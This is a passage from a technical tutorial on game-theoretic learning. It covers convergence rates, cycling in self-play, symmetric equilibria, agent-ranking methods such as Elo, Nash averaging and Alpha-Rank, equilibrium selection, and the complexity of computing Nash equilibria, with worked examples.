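|---|---|---|---|
| All own payoffs, without noise | (log d)/t | 2 times as many | Cai and colleagues |
| Own payoff and opponent's action | √(d/t) | 4 times as many | Zhang |
| Own payoff only | t^(−1/4) | 16 times as many | Fiegel and colleagues (2026) |

The last two rates omit logarithmic factors, and all three omit constants, which can matter more than the rate. With three actions per player and 95% confidence, the settings in Zhang's algorithm make its first phase last at least 8.7 million rounds, and that phase lowers the guaranteed gap only from 2 to 1.

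### Choosing a rule

If the payoff table is known and small enough, linear programming finds a Nash equilibrium directly. For larger tables, multiplicative weights or regret matching works well, and there is little reason to avoid averaging the policies when they are lists of probabilities. Fictitious play is useful when only a best-response routine is available, but its convergence guarantee becomes very weak as the number of actions grows.

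If policies are neural networks, a sensible starting point is to train with an optimistic, extragradient or regularized update and deploy the current network. Zhang and Stella note that optimistic methods tend to get worse when payoffs are noisy, which is a reason to prefer regularization when training from sampled games. None of the convergence theorems above covers neural-network policies, so the gap still has to be measured. In self-play, the training program can also record both players' actions, so it doesn't have to accept the slower rate for players who see only their own payoffs.

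### Plots that reveal cycling

The most useful plot shows the duality gap of the current policies and of the average policies on the same logarithmic axes. If the gap of the average policies falls while the gap of the current policies stays level or rises, the players are cycling. A rate of t^(−1/2) appears on these axes as a straight line with slope −½. A geometric rate appears as a straight line only if the horizontal axis is linear and the vertical axis stays logarithmic.

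In small games, one can also plot one player's probability of an action against the other player's. In Matching Pennies, the resulting curve is an outward spiral, a closed loop or an inward spiral. For slow cycles like those in Moon's example, it is better to plot a probability against the logarithm of time, because on a linear axis the latest swing can look like a policy that has settled.

Payoffs during training are a poor guide to progress. In the fictitious play example, every round is a draw, so a plot of rewards would be flat from the beginning. A plot of the lowest gap so far never rises, so it hides later deterioration, and smoothing the gap curve can hide oscillations. Matches between saved versions are more informative. If version 2 beats version 1 and version 3 beats version 2, but version 1 beats version 3, the agents may be cycling through strategies.

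What a plot shows also depends on how distance from equilibrium is measured. Lazarsfeld and colleagues prove that in some two-by-two games, optimistic multiplicative weights reaches a small duality gap while its probabilities are still far from those of the equilibrium. The duality gap is the better measure if the aim is to be hard to exploit.

In sequential games, computing the gap takes a lot of computation because it requires a best-response calculation. For their form of regret matching, Li and Huang found a signal that is easier to compute, the growth per round in the squared length of the vector of accumulated regrets. Near a unique equilibrium, this growth is roughly proportional to the squared gap. In Kuhn and Leduc poker, a related quantity tracked the gap closely enough to monitor progress with 126 and 64 times fewer best-response calculations, respectively, than checking the gap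 every round.

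## What symmetry adds: shared policies, self-play and ranking

In a symmetric game, one trained agent can play in any seat. Developers rely on this in self-play, where a network learns by playing against copies of itself, and in teams of identical robots. Symmetry also matters for ranking, because a table of results for every pair of agents is symmetric once each pair has played in both seats.

### One policy for every seat

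Nash proved in 1951 that every finite symmetric game has a symmetric equilibrium, in which all players use the same mixed policy. His existence proof uses a map that shifts each player towards policies that would have earned more. If all players start with the same mixed policy, they have the same possible gains, so the map gives them all the same new mixed policy. Brouwer's theorem therefore applies to the map restricted to shared mixed policies, and guarantees that the map leaves at least one of them unchanged. When every player uses that policy, the game is in equilibrium. Nash's theorem also covers his wider notion of symmetry, so at least one equilibrium is unchanged by every symmetry of the game.

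A developer can therefore train one policy for all seats and still hope to reach an equilibrium. Sharing the policy also lets the learner pool experience from every seat.

A shared policy can even prevent accidents. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each either swerves or goes straight. Tewolde and colleagues use these payoffs:

| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
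| **Straight** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

In the symmetric equilibrium, each driver swerves with probability 0.9 and has an expected payoff of −0.1. (The paper prints 0.1, without the minus sign.) The game also has two pure equilibria, in which one driver swerves and the other goes straight. But if each driver picks the equilibrium it prefers, both go straight and get −10.

### The price of sharing

Sharing a policy lowers the payoff players can achieve when they need to do different things. Suppose two players both get 1 if they choose different actions and 0 if they choose the same one. If they share a policy that picks the first action with probability p, and each samples from it independently, they choose different actions with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most ½. With separate policies, one player can always pick the first action and the other the second, so both always get 1.

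The loss grows with the number of players. If n agents must cover n tasks, one each, a shared policy succeeds with probability at most n!/nⁿ, which is about 4% for five agents.

These limits apply only when nothing distinguishes the agents. A network that receives its seat number as an input can act differently in each seat, and so can agents that observe different things. If the game is repeated, the two players above can also choose by coin toss until their actions differ, then keep repeating those actions. On average they fail once before they succeed.

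Players sometimes do better by giving up on the best outcome. Tewolde and colleagues describe a game in which two players each name a colour. They each receive 10 if both name red, 12 if both name the same one of yellow, blue or green, and nothing if their colours differ. If nothing distinguishes the three better colours, the players can only guess among them, which earns 12/3 = 4 on average, so red is the best choice. This matters for agents that must cooperate with partners they have never met.

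### Local optima of a shared policy

In *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) study what gradient methods find when a team shares one policy. They prove that in a common-reward game, any locally optimal shared policy is a Nash equilibrium, so no player can gain by switching alone, even to a very different policy.

With two players the proof takes a few lines. A symmetric common-reward game has A = Aᵀ, and a shared policy x earns xᵀAx. Suppose policy i would be a profitable deviation for one player, so that (Ax)ᵢ > xᵀAx. Let both players move a small fraction ε of their probability to i. Their payoff changes by

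2ε((Ax)ᵢ − xᵀAx) + (a term of order ε²).

For small enough ε this is positive, so x is not a local optimum. The same argument works for more players, because a small shift is far more likely to change one player's action than several at once.

The converse fails in the coordination game, where tossing fair coins is an equilibrium but also the worst shared policy. Any shift by both players towards the same action improves on it.

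A team at a local optimum therefore has to retrain at least two members to improve. In the game that rewards different choices, let the players' probabilities for the first action be ½ + a and ½ + b. Their payoff is then ½ − 2ab. At a = b = 0, neither player can gain by changing alone, but both gain if they move in opposite directions. Outside certain degenerate games, Emmons and colleagues prove that if players can use different policies, a locally optimal shared policy remains locally optimal only if it is deterministic.

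They then measured how often the best shared policy is mixed, and so unstable. They generated 100 games for every combination of two to five players and two to five actions, and made 20 optimization attempts on each. The best policy found was mixed in 36% to 60% of games with random payoffs, depending on the number of players and actions, and never in coordination games, where matching actions always gives the highest payoff. In some settings a single attempt found the best known solution as rarely as 24% of the time, but the best of ten attempts found it at least 87% of the time.

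A shared policy can earn nearly the best possible reward even when the best outcome requires agents to act differently. In one example, ten robots earn 1 if all choose action a, and 1 + ε if exactly one chooses b and the other nine choose c. A shared policy that randomizes between b and c reaches the second outcome at most 39% of the time, so always choosing a is better when ε is small. Always choosing a is also stable because it is deterministic.

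The theorem assumes that a player can move a little probability to any single action. A Gaussian policy can't do this, so the proof does not apply to many continuous-control agents.

### Computing a symmetric equilibrium

Requiring symmetry can make a game harder to solve. In a two-player common-reward game, the largest entry of the table is an equilibrium, but it may require the players to choose different actions. *The Complexity of Symmetric Bimatrix Games with Common Payoffs* (Ghosh and Hollender, 2024) proves that finding a symmetric equilibrium is as hard as finding a point where gradient descent stops on a general smooth function. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm that gives a very precise answer, but gradient descent is fast enough for moderate precision.

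Finding a symmetric equilibrium in general two-player games is about as hard as computing a Brouwer fixed point, which computer scientists believe is hard. The problem is much easier in two-player zero-sum games. Tewolde and colleagues show how to find an equilibrium that respects all of a game's symmetries in polynomial time, without first finding the symmetries.

This advantage disappears when teams play each other. *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2025) considers two teams of three with identical options and opposed interests. Finding an equilibrium in which both teams play alike is as hard as finding a Brouwer fixed point. If both teams run the same learning rule from the same starting point, they always play alike, so they can only converge to this kind of equilibrium. Under standard assumptions,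 no such rule can reach one quickly in every game.

Symmetry within teams makes expected payoffs easier to compute. For teams whose members share a reward and a policy, *DelAC* (2026) counts how many players choose each action, as in a heuristic payoff table, which reduces the computation from exponential to polynomial in the number of agents.

### Symmetric zero-sum games have value 0

A two-player game that is both symmetric and zero-sum has A = −Aᵀ. The number xᵀAx equals its own transpose, so for every mixture x

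xᵀAx = xᵀAᵀx = −xᵀAx,

and therefore xᵀAx = 0. Any mixture breaks even on average against itself.

The value v of the game must then be 0 as well. Let x be a mixture that guarantees the row player at least v. If the column player also uses x, the row player gets 0, so v can't be above 0. It can't be below 0 either, by the same argument with the players' roles swapped.

An equilibrium mixture therefore never loses on average to any opponent. Conversely, any mixture that never loses on average is an equilibrium policy for either seat, so one policy is enough for both. If both players use x, NashConv is max(Ax) − min(Aᵀx) = 2 max(Ax). Exploitability is half of that, max(Ax), which is the highest average payoff any policy can get against x.

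These results extend to every two-player zero-sum game if a coin toss decides who sits where. A player then needs a pair of policies, row i for one seat and column j for the other. Against a player with the pair (i′, j′), the expected payoff is

(A[i, j′] − A[i′, j])/2.

Swapping the two pairs reverses the sign, so the new table is antisymmetric. Matching Pennies has four pairs, where HT, for example, means showing heads as the row player and tails as the column player. HT beats HH, HH beats TH, TH beats TT, and TT beats HT, each by 1, while HT draws with TH and HH draws with TT. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, treat turn-based games similarly by having any two agents play each other twice, once in each seat. The new table is larger than the original, because m rows and k columns become mk rows and mk columns.

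### The replicator equation

Biologists describe learning in symmetric games with a large population in which each member has one policy. Members meet at random, and policies that earn more than average spread. If x lists the population's shares, the share of policy i changes at the rate

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ((Ax)ᵢ − xᵀAx).

This is the replicator equation. Multiplicative weights becomes the same equation when a player trains against itself with very small steps. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defectors always earn more than cooperators, so any population that contains some defectors ends up consisting almost entirely of them.

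In Rock-Paper-Scissors, the average payoff xᵀAx is 0. At shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, Rock, Paper and Scissors earn −0.1, 0.3 and −0.2, so their shares change at rates of −0.05, 0.09 and −0.04. Paper's share grows first, then Scissors' share grows because Scissors beats Paper, and then Rock's share grows because Rock beats Scissors.

The population never settles. The growth rates of the three shares, each measured relative to the share itself, are

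(x_S − x_P) + (x_R − x_S) + (x_P − x_R) = 0

when added together, so the product of the shares stays constant. It starts at 0.03 here, while equal shares would give 1/27, or about 0.037. The population therefore travels around a closed loop and never reaches the equilibrium in the middle, though its average over a whole loop is exactly ⅓ for each action.

With small changes to the payoffs, the population no longer follows a closed loop. If the gain from a win is larger than the penalty for a loss, the product of the shares rises and the population spirals in to equal shares, while a smaller gain makes it spiral outwards. Both variants are still symmetric but no longer zero-sum.

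The equation also can't introduce a policy that nobody uses, so a population that plays only Rock will keep playing only Rock, even though this is not a Nash equilibrium.

### Splitting a table into ratings and cycles

Real games combine differences in overall skill with cycles, and any antisymmetric table can be split into a part for each. Let rᵢ be the average of row i, including the 0 on the diagonal. The **transitive part** has entries rᵢ − rⱼ, as if each agent had a single level of skill. The **cyclic part** is the remainder. Each of its rows sums to 0, so an agent's gains against some opponents in this part equal its losses to others.

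Take three agents with these payoffs:

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1** | 0 | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| **Agent 2** | −0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| **Agent 3** | 0.3 | −0.6 | 0 | −0.1 |

The ratings are 0.1, 0 and −0.1, which gives this split:

| Pair | Payoff | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 against 2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 2 against 3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
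| 1 against 3 | −0.3 | 0.2 | −0.5 |

Agent 1 has the highest rating but loses to agent 3, which has the lowest. If the cyclic part were 0.1 instead of 0.5, the payoffs would be 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, and the higher-rated agent would win every pairing.

*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) extends the split into transitive and cyclic parts to games between neural networks, where the "table" is a function of two sets of weights. For trained agents, the result depends on which agents are in the table. Ratings are averages over those agents, so adding one can change them. A game can also look transitive only because nobody has yet trained the agent that would complete a cycle.

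### When training against the latest copy works

In the simplest form of self-play, an agent trains until it beats its latest version, then trains against the new one. If the game is purely transitive, the new version must have a higher rating to win, so every step improves the agent against everyone. With the smaller cyclic part above, self-play moves from agent 3 to agent 2 to agent 1 and stops, but with the larger one, agent 3 beats agent 1 and the process starts again.

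In a transitive game, one could instead train against a fixed opponent, but win rates carry little information once the skill gap is large. Under the Elo system, a player who is 800 points ahead wins 99% of games, and a further small gain in skill changes the win rate only 4% as much as it would between equal players. Self-play avoids this problem because the opponent improves too.

Balduzzi and colleagues tested three alternatives on two games with strong cycles: PSRO with an equilibrium solver, PSRO with equal weights on all past agents, and a new variant called "rectified Nash". Rectified Nash takes each agent that the equilibrium uses and trains it only against the agents it beats or draws with, so that it builds on its strengths. The first game was Colonel Blotto, in which each player distributes ten coins over three areas and whoever wins more areas wins. The second was differentiable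 Lotto, in which the players place servers on a map to attract nine customers.

Single agents are hard to compare in a cyclic game, but whole populations can be compared. The *relative population performance* of P against Q is the value of the zero-sum game in which one player chooses agents from P and the other from Q. For example, a population with only Rock scores −1 against one with all three actions. Adding an agent to P never lowers its score against Q.

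The rectified method scored highest over a wide range of training budgets, the two other PSRO variants were about equal, and self-play came last. Self-play scored low partly because only its final agent was kept. Keeping all its past agents narrowed the gap in Lotto, where self-play still came last, and put it slightly ahead of the two other PSRO variants in Blotto. The budgets also left out the computation needed to fill in the payoff tables.

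Ignoring weaknesses can make a learner miss a stronger action. Suppose Rock-Paper-Scissors had a fourth action that earned 0.4 against each of the other three. Rock would train only against Rock and Scissors, and against those two Rock earns 0.5 on average while the new action earns 0.4. The same holds for Paper and Scissors, so a learner with exact best responses would never find the new action, even though it beats the other three.

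#### Which past opponents to keep

Hernandez and colleagues compared ways of choosing past opponents for self-play in ten-round Rock-Paper-Scissors matches, where agents remember the last three rounds. They trained a network with each method for 12,800 matches, saved 100 versions of it along the way, and played all the saved versions against each other.

| Opponents during training | Result |
|---|---|
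| Latest version only | Beats the version just before it, but cycles between winning and losing against older ones |
| Later half of its history | Beats most versions from that half, but often loses to older ones |
| Whole history, equally often | Beats most earlier versions |
| PSRO with an equilibrium solver | Improves at first, but versions after the 37th lose to versions 20 to 26 |

Each pair played only 30 matches, so a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. The published tables also come from one run per method. The overall patterns are clearer than any single entry.

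Comparing populations instead of individual agents gave a different result. The latest-version method's relative population performance against each of the others ended close to zero, and it did slightly better than the whole-history method and PSRO. By cycling, it had quickly produced a Rock player, a Paper player and a Scissors player, and a mixture of those three is an equilibrium. So a developer who can deploy only one agent should keep old opponents in training, while one who can deploy a mixture may only need to save old versions.

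### Spinning tops

Self-play has nevertheless produced superhuman programs in games that contain cycles. Czarnecki and colleagues suggest that games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, where height is skill and width is the amount of cycling among policies at that skill level. There are few ways to play perfectly and few ways to lose to everyone, but many styles in between that beat one another in cycles.

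"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that the middle of the top can be extremely wide. Suppose the players can exchange n bits of information through their moves while either can still win. Then 2ⁿ policies can use their opening moves to signal which policy each player is using, and the designated loser can lose on purpose. These policies can therefore produce any table of wins, draws and losses among themselves, including one long cycle.

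| Game | Bits the players can exchange | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Tic-Tac-Toe | 5.58 | Any 47-by-47 table |
| Go | At least 1,000 | A cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ policies |
| StarCraft, Dota or Quake, ten minutes | At least 36,000 | A cycle of at least 2³⁶⁰⁰⁰ policies |

Nobody trying to win would play like this, so the theorem shows that cycles exist but not that learners fall into them. To look for the full spinning-top shape, Czarnecki and colleagues built payoff tables for nine real games. They grouped the policies in each table by computing an equilibrium, removing the policies it used, and repeating with the rest. The order of removal measures skill, and the size of each group measures cycling. They found the shape in all nine games. *JiangJun* (2023) reports the same shape in over 10,000 human games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, with the most cycling at intermediate skill.

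The shape explains why large populations help. No action in Rock-Paper-Scissors beats all three, so an agent that beats a population of all three has to come from a higher level. An agent therefore has to improve to beat a population that covers its whole level. The population can be smaller near the top, where levels are narrow.

The attacks on KataGo are a problem for the spinning-top hypothesis. KataGo beats strong humans, the adversary beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the adversary. Either there are more cycles among the strongest strategies than the hypothesis suggests, or a superhuman program can still be far from optimal play.

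### Elo ratings

The Elo system gives each player a rating r and predicts that player i beats player j with probability

1/(1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400)).

After each game, both ratings move in proportion to the difference between the result and the prediction. They stop changing on average when each player's predicted number of wins equals the actual number.

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, point out that Elo assumes a transitive game. Rock, Paper and Scissors all get the same rating, so it predicts even odds for matches whose result is certain. They also found a cycle among real Go programs. The first two here are versions of AlphaGo, one with only a value network and one with only a policy network:

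| Match | Actual win rate | Elo's prediction | With two extra numbers per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value network against policy network | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| Policy network against Zen | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Value network against Zen | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

Elo picks the wrong winner in two of the three matches. The last column comes from their extension of Elo, which gives each player a pair of numbers (c, d) and adds cᵢdⱼ − dᵢcⱼ to the difference in ratings. This term is antisymmetric and can represent a cycle. But the extended rating no longer gives the single ordering of players that most people want from a rating.

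Adding copies of an agent also changes Elo ratings. Suppose Rock beats Scissors, Scissors beats Paper and Paper beats Rock, each with probability 0.75, so all three have a rating of 0. If we add a second Scissors, Rock rises to 44 and Paper falls to −44, though no agent has changed. As we add more copies of Scissors, these ratings approach 191 and −191.

### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed weighting opponents by an equilibrium of the table instead of counting them equally. If p is the equilibrium mixture, agent i's rating is (Ap)ᵢ, its average payoff against that mixture. No agent can have a positive rating, and every agent with positive probability in p has a rating of 0. If the table contains two copies of Scissors, they share its probability of ⅓ and all ratings stay at 0.

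A table can have many equilibria, so the method picks the one with maximum entropy, meaning the most evenly spread. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) gives a short proof that this equilibrium is unique. In a zero-sum game, any mixture of two equilibrium policies is also an equilibrium policy, and entropy is strictly concave, so only one equilibrium policy can maximize it.

When there are several equilibria, adding a copy of an agent can still change the ratings. Suppose agents 1 and 2 draw with each other, and agent 3 loses to agent 1 by 0.2 and to agent 2 by 0.8. Any mixture of agents 1 and 2 is an equilibrium policy. The most even one gives each probability ½, so agent 3 has a rating of −0.5. If we add a copy of agent 1, the most even equilibrium gives agent 1, its copy and agent 2 probability ⅓ each, and agent 3's rating rises to −0.4.

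Noise distorts the ratings more in the same example. If agent 1 appears to beat agent 2 by 0.001, the equilibrium uses only agent 1, and agent 3's rating rises to −0.2. If agent 2 appears to beat agent 1 by 0.001, agent 3's rating falls to −0.8. Balduzzi and colleagues themselves want a rating method to be robust to small changes in the data.

The equilibrium probabilities are an even worse guide to quality than the ratings. Among the first 92 versions in Hernandez and colleagues' PSRO run, the 92nd had the largest probability, about 3%. Adding the last eight versions to the table reduced that probability to about 1%.

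Nash averaging can also rate agents on tasks, by treating the tasks as players whose payoffs rise as the agents' scores fall. On Atari games, Balduzzi and colleagues found that humans tied with the best agents of 2018, although those agents had higher scores on many games. The method gives weight to tasks that expose weaknesses, which is useful if the tasks are sound. But a broken task on which every agent gets the lowest possible score could receive all the weight, which would give every agent the same rating.

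### Alpha-Rank

*α-Rank* (2019) ranks agents using a model of evolution instead of an equilibrium. Everyone in a population uses the same agent until a mutant with another agent appears. The mutant either dies out or takes over, and it is more likely to take over if it earns more. A parameter α determines how strongly payoffs affect that likelihood. An agent's score is the fraction of time that the population uses it in the long run. Analysts usually raise α until the ranking stops changing.

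Among seven versions of AlphaGo, the full program got a score of 1 and the rest got 0. Chess gave a less obvious result. In a table of 56 versions of AlphaZero, saved at different points in training, these ranked highest:

| Share of training completed | Score |
|---|---|
| 99.4% | 0.39 |
| 93.9% | 0.22 |
| 98.7% | 0.19 |
| 94.7% | 0.14 |
| 86.4% | 0.05 |
| 88.8% | 0.01 |

The version saved at 86.4% ranked above several that had trained for longer, so it might be worth studying what the later versions had forgotten.

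Alpha-Rank gives a single ranking for any game, including general-sum games with many players, where Nash equilibria are hard to compute and may conflict. *OpenSpiel* (2019), a software library for research on games, lists this as Alpha-Rank's practical advantage over rankings based on Nash equilibrium. With several populations, however, the model needs a state for every joint policy, as *αᵅ-Rank* (2019) explains, so six players with ten policies each require a million states.

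It doesn't protect against copies either. With a second Scissors and a large α, a population of Paper players has two ways to be replaced, while a population of Rock players still has only one. Paper therefore survives half as long as Rock:

| Method | Rock, Paper, Scissors | After adding a second Scissors |
|---|---|---|
| Elo, with 75% wins | 0, 0, 0 | 44, −44, and 0 for each Scissors |
| Nash averaging | 0, 0, 0 | 0 for all |
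| Alpha-Rank, large α | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0.4, 0.2, and 0.2 for each Scissors |

When α is large, the size of an agent's advantage also has no effect. An agent that wins 51% of its matches replaces its opponent as surely as one that wins 99%, so a small error in an estimated table can reverse a transition and change the whole ranking.

### Rating language models

Public leaderboards often rank language models with Elo-style ratings fitted to people's votes between pairs of answers. These ratings can therefore have the same problems with cycles and copies. Copies are common because developers release many similar models and users send many similar prompts.

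How well an equilibrium rating protects against this problem depends on the class of game. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) shows that choosing the maximum-entropy equilibrium can fail in general-sum games. It uses a version of Chicken in which each driver receives a payoff of −12 in a crash. The maximum-entropy equilibrium is the symmetric one, where both drivers swerve with probability 11/12, and it gives both actions the same rating.

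If each driver gets a second, identical way of going straight, the driver who goes straight in a pure equilibrium can split their probability equally between the two. This raises that equilibrium's total entropy from 0 to ln 2, or about 0.693, while the symmetric equilibrium's entropy rises only from 0.574 to 0.689. The method therefore switches to an equilibrium where one driver swerves and the other goes straight. The ratings of the second driver's actions become 0 for swerving and 1 for going straight, so adding a duplicate option has changed which behaviour the method rates as better.

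## Equilibria in general-sum and many-player games

In Bach or Stravinsky, two friends can each follow an equilibrium and still both get 0. This happens if the row player goes to Bach because (Bach, Bach) is an equilibrium and the column player goes to Stravinsky because (Stravinsky, Stravinsky) is one. Players can't miscoordinate this way in a two-player zero-sum game, because its equilibria are interchangeable. The Prisoner's Dilemma has only one equilibrium, so the suspects can't choose different ones, but that equilibrium gives each of them −3, when mutual silence would give each −1.

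An equilibrium policy also no longer guarantees its equilibrium payoff. In the mixed equilibrium of Bach or Stravinsky, the row player chooses Bach with probability 3/5 and has an expected payoff of 6/5. Against a column player who always chooses Stravinsky, the same policy earns only 4/5 on average. Choosing Bach with probability 2/5 would guarantee the row player an expected payoff of 6/5, the same as in equilibrium, whatever the column player does.

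### The stag hunt and equilibrium selection

Two hunters each choose between hunting a stag, which takes both of them, and catching a hare, which either can do alone.

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

The hunters are in equilibrium if both hunt the stag or if both catch hares. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two ways to compare such equilibria in their 1988 theory of equilibrium selection. One equilibrium *payoff-dominates* another if it gives every player more, as the stag equilibrium does here. An equilibrium *risk-dominates* another if it is safer when players are unsure what the others will do. In a game with two players and two policies each, we calculate how much each player would lose by being the only one to leave an equilibrium, then multiply the two losses. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant.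 A hunter who leaves the stag equilibrium loses 1, so its product is 1 × 1 = 1. A hunter who leaves the hare equilibrium loses 3, so its product is 3 × 3 = 9, and the hare equilibrium is risk-dominant.

If the other hunter chooses the stag with probability q, hunting the stag earns 4q and catching a hare earns 3. The stag is worth hunting only if q is at least ¾. If a hare were worth 1 instead of 3, a probability of ¼ would be enough, and the stag equilibrium would be both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant.

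Hunting the stag becomes riskier with more players. Suppose ten hunters must all take part to catch the stag, with the same payoffs. If each of the other nine independently takes part with probability 0.9, the probability that they all do is 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, and hunting the stag earns about 1.5 on average. The stag is worth hunting only if each of them takes part with a probability of at least about 0.97.

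Mathematics alone doesn't determine which criterion should take priority when the two disagree. Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance, but Harsanyi later favoured risk dominance. In Bach or Stravinsky, neither criterion chooses between the two concerts, because each friend prefers a different one and the products of the losses are equal (3 × 2 and 2 × 3). A rule that uses only payoffs and treats the friends alike can choose only the mixed equilibrium, which both like less than going to either concert together.

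A game can have many equilibria, and the definition of equilibrium doesn't determine which one independent players should expect. This is called the equilibrium selection problem. The number of equilibria can grow quickly with the number of options. If two players each get 10 for choosing the same one of m options and 0 otherwise, it is an equilibrium for both to mix evenly over any given non-empty set of options. That makes 2ᵐ − 1 equilibria, or 1,023 for ten options, with expected payoffs from 10 down to 1. People often solve the problem with information that the payoff table leaves out, such as a convention, a conversation or a shared history. Agents from separate training runs have none of these unless their developers provide them.

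### Finding every equilibrium of a small game

Linear programming doesn't solve general-sum games, because the row player's best mixture no longer follows from the row player's own payoffs. For small two-player tables we can use support enumeration, which applies the earlier method of guessing and checking to every possible pair of supports. The support of a mixed policy is the set of policies it uses with positive probability. Take this game:

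| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 6, 3 | 0, 1 |
| **Middle** | 4, 1 | 3, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 2 | 5, 1 |

1. Check the six cells for pure equilibria. Only (Top, Left) passes. At (Bottom, Right), for example, the column player would gain 1 by switching to Left.
2. List the larger supports. Unless a game has certain exact ties, both players use the same number of policies in every equilibrium. The column player must therefore use both columns, and the row player must use two of the three rows.
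3. For each pair of rows, solve the two indifference conditions.
4. Discard any pair that needs a negative probability or leaves out a row that would earn more.

| Rows used | Probability of Left | Row player's mixture | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top, Middle | 3/5 | ⅓, ⅔ | Equilibrium, worth 3.6 and 1.67 |
| Middle, Bottom | ⅓ | ½, ½ | Equilibrium, worth 3.33 and 1.5 |
| Top, Bottom | 5/11 | −1, 2 | Not an equilibrium |

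The last pair fails both tests. The column player prefers Left against both Top and Bottom, so no mixture of those rows can make Left and Right equally good. Middle would also earn the row player about 3.45 against the column mixture that makes Top and Bottom equally good, compared with 2.73 from either of those rows.

The game has three equilibria, and both players like (Top, Left) best. A program that stops at the first equilibrium it finds might return one of the other two.

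With m policies per player, there are C(2m, m) − 1 support pairs of equal size. That is 19 for m = 3, 184,755 for m = 10 and about 138 billion for m = 20. Games with exact ties can also have equilibria with supports of different sizes, so a program has to check more pairs to be sure of finding every equilibrium.

### Lemke–Howson: following a path to one equilibrium

Carlton Lemke and Joseph Howson published a method in 1964 that finds one equilibrium without trying all the supports. In an equilibrium, every policy is either unused or a best response. The method chooses one policy that may break this rule for a while, and changes one player's mixture at a time so that every other policy obeys it. Suppose we exempt Middle:

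1. The row player starts with Middle. The column player's best response is Right.
2. The column player plays Right. The row player's best response is Bottom.
3. The row player moves probability from Middle to Bottom until Left becomes as good as Right for the column player. This happens at ½ each.
4. The column player moves probability from Right to Left until Middle earns as much as Bottom. This happens when Left has probability ⅓.

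Middle is now a best response, so no policy breaks the rule and the players are at the second mixed equilibrium in the table. Exempting Top leads to (Top, Left) instead. Of the five policies we could exempt at the start, three lead to (Top, Left) and two lead to the equilibrium with Middle and Bottom. None leads to the equilibrium with Top and Middle, but we can reach it by restarting from (Top, Left) and exempting Middle.

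Without ties, the path never branches or returns to an earlier point, so it must end. The same argument shows that games without ties have an odd number of equilibria, because for any fixed exempt policy the paths join the equilibria in pairs, except for one equilibrium that is joined to the artificial starting point where neither player has chosen anything.

The method is often fast, but Rahul Savani and Bernhard von Stengel constructed games in which it takes exponentially many steps from every possible starting point. With three or more players, the indifference conditions contain products of several players' probabilities, so neither method reduces to solving linear equations.

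### PPAD: hard to find, certain to exist

Researchers usually show that a problem is hard by studying a yes-or-no question, such as whether a timetable without clashes exists. Asking whether an equilibrium exists doesn't help, because Nash proved that every finite game has one. Christos Papadimitriou introduced the class PPAD in 1994 for search problems such as finding an equilibrium, in which a solution must exist but may be hard to find.

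The standard problem in the class is End-of-Line. It has 2ⁿ points joined by arrows, with at most one arrow into each point and one out. There are too many points to list, so two short programs compute which point comes before and after any given one. Given one point where a line begins, we have to find another point where a line begins or ends. One must exist, because the line from the given point can't loop back on itself and there are only finitely many points, so it has to end. Following the arrows always works but may take exponentially many steps. PPAD contains the problems that we can translate efficiently into End-of-Line, and the Lemke-Howson path shows that finding an equilibrium of a two-player game is one of them.

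Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved the reverse translation for four-player games, and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng then proved it for two-player games. Finding an equilibrium is therefore PPAD-complete, meaning that a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in PPAD. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists.

### How close an efficient method can get

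An approximate equilibrium may be easier to find. In this literature, payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and the error is the ε of an ε-Nash equilibrium.

Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta showed in 2003 that an approximate equilibrium needs only a small sample of policies from each player. If each player has N policies, draws about (log N)/ε² from their equilibrium mixture and plays those equally often, sampling error changes the payoffs by at most about ε. Trying all samples of that size finds an approximate equilibrium in about N^((log N)/ε²) steps. For a fixed ε, this grows faster than any polynomial in N but much more slowly than an exponential.

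Aviad Rubinstein proved in 2016 that, for some constant error ε, any algorithm needs roughly N^(log N) steps, assuming that End-of-Line takes almost exponential time (PPAD-ETH). Under this assumption, no polynomial-time method works for arbitrarily small fixed errors, but one could still exist for a larger error such as 0.3. Golowich (2026), in *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*, used GPT-5.6 to extend the lower bound to errors that shrink as the game grows, where the dependence on 1/ε² is also close to the best possible. That result relies on a further conjecture, PCP for PPAD, which states that a related problem stays hard even if a small fraction of the players can still gain a lot by deviating. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists a proof of this conjecture by an internal OpenAI model.

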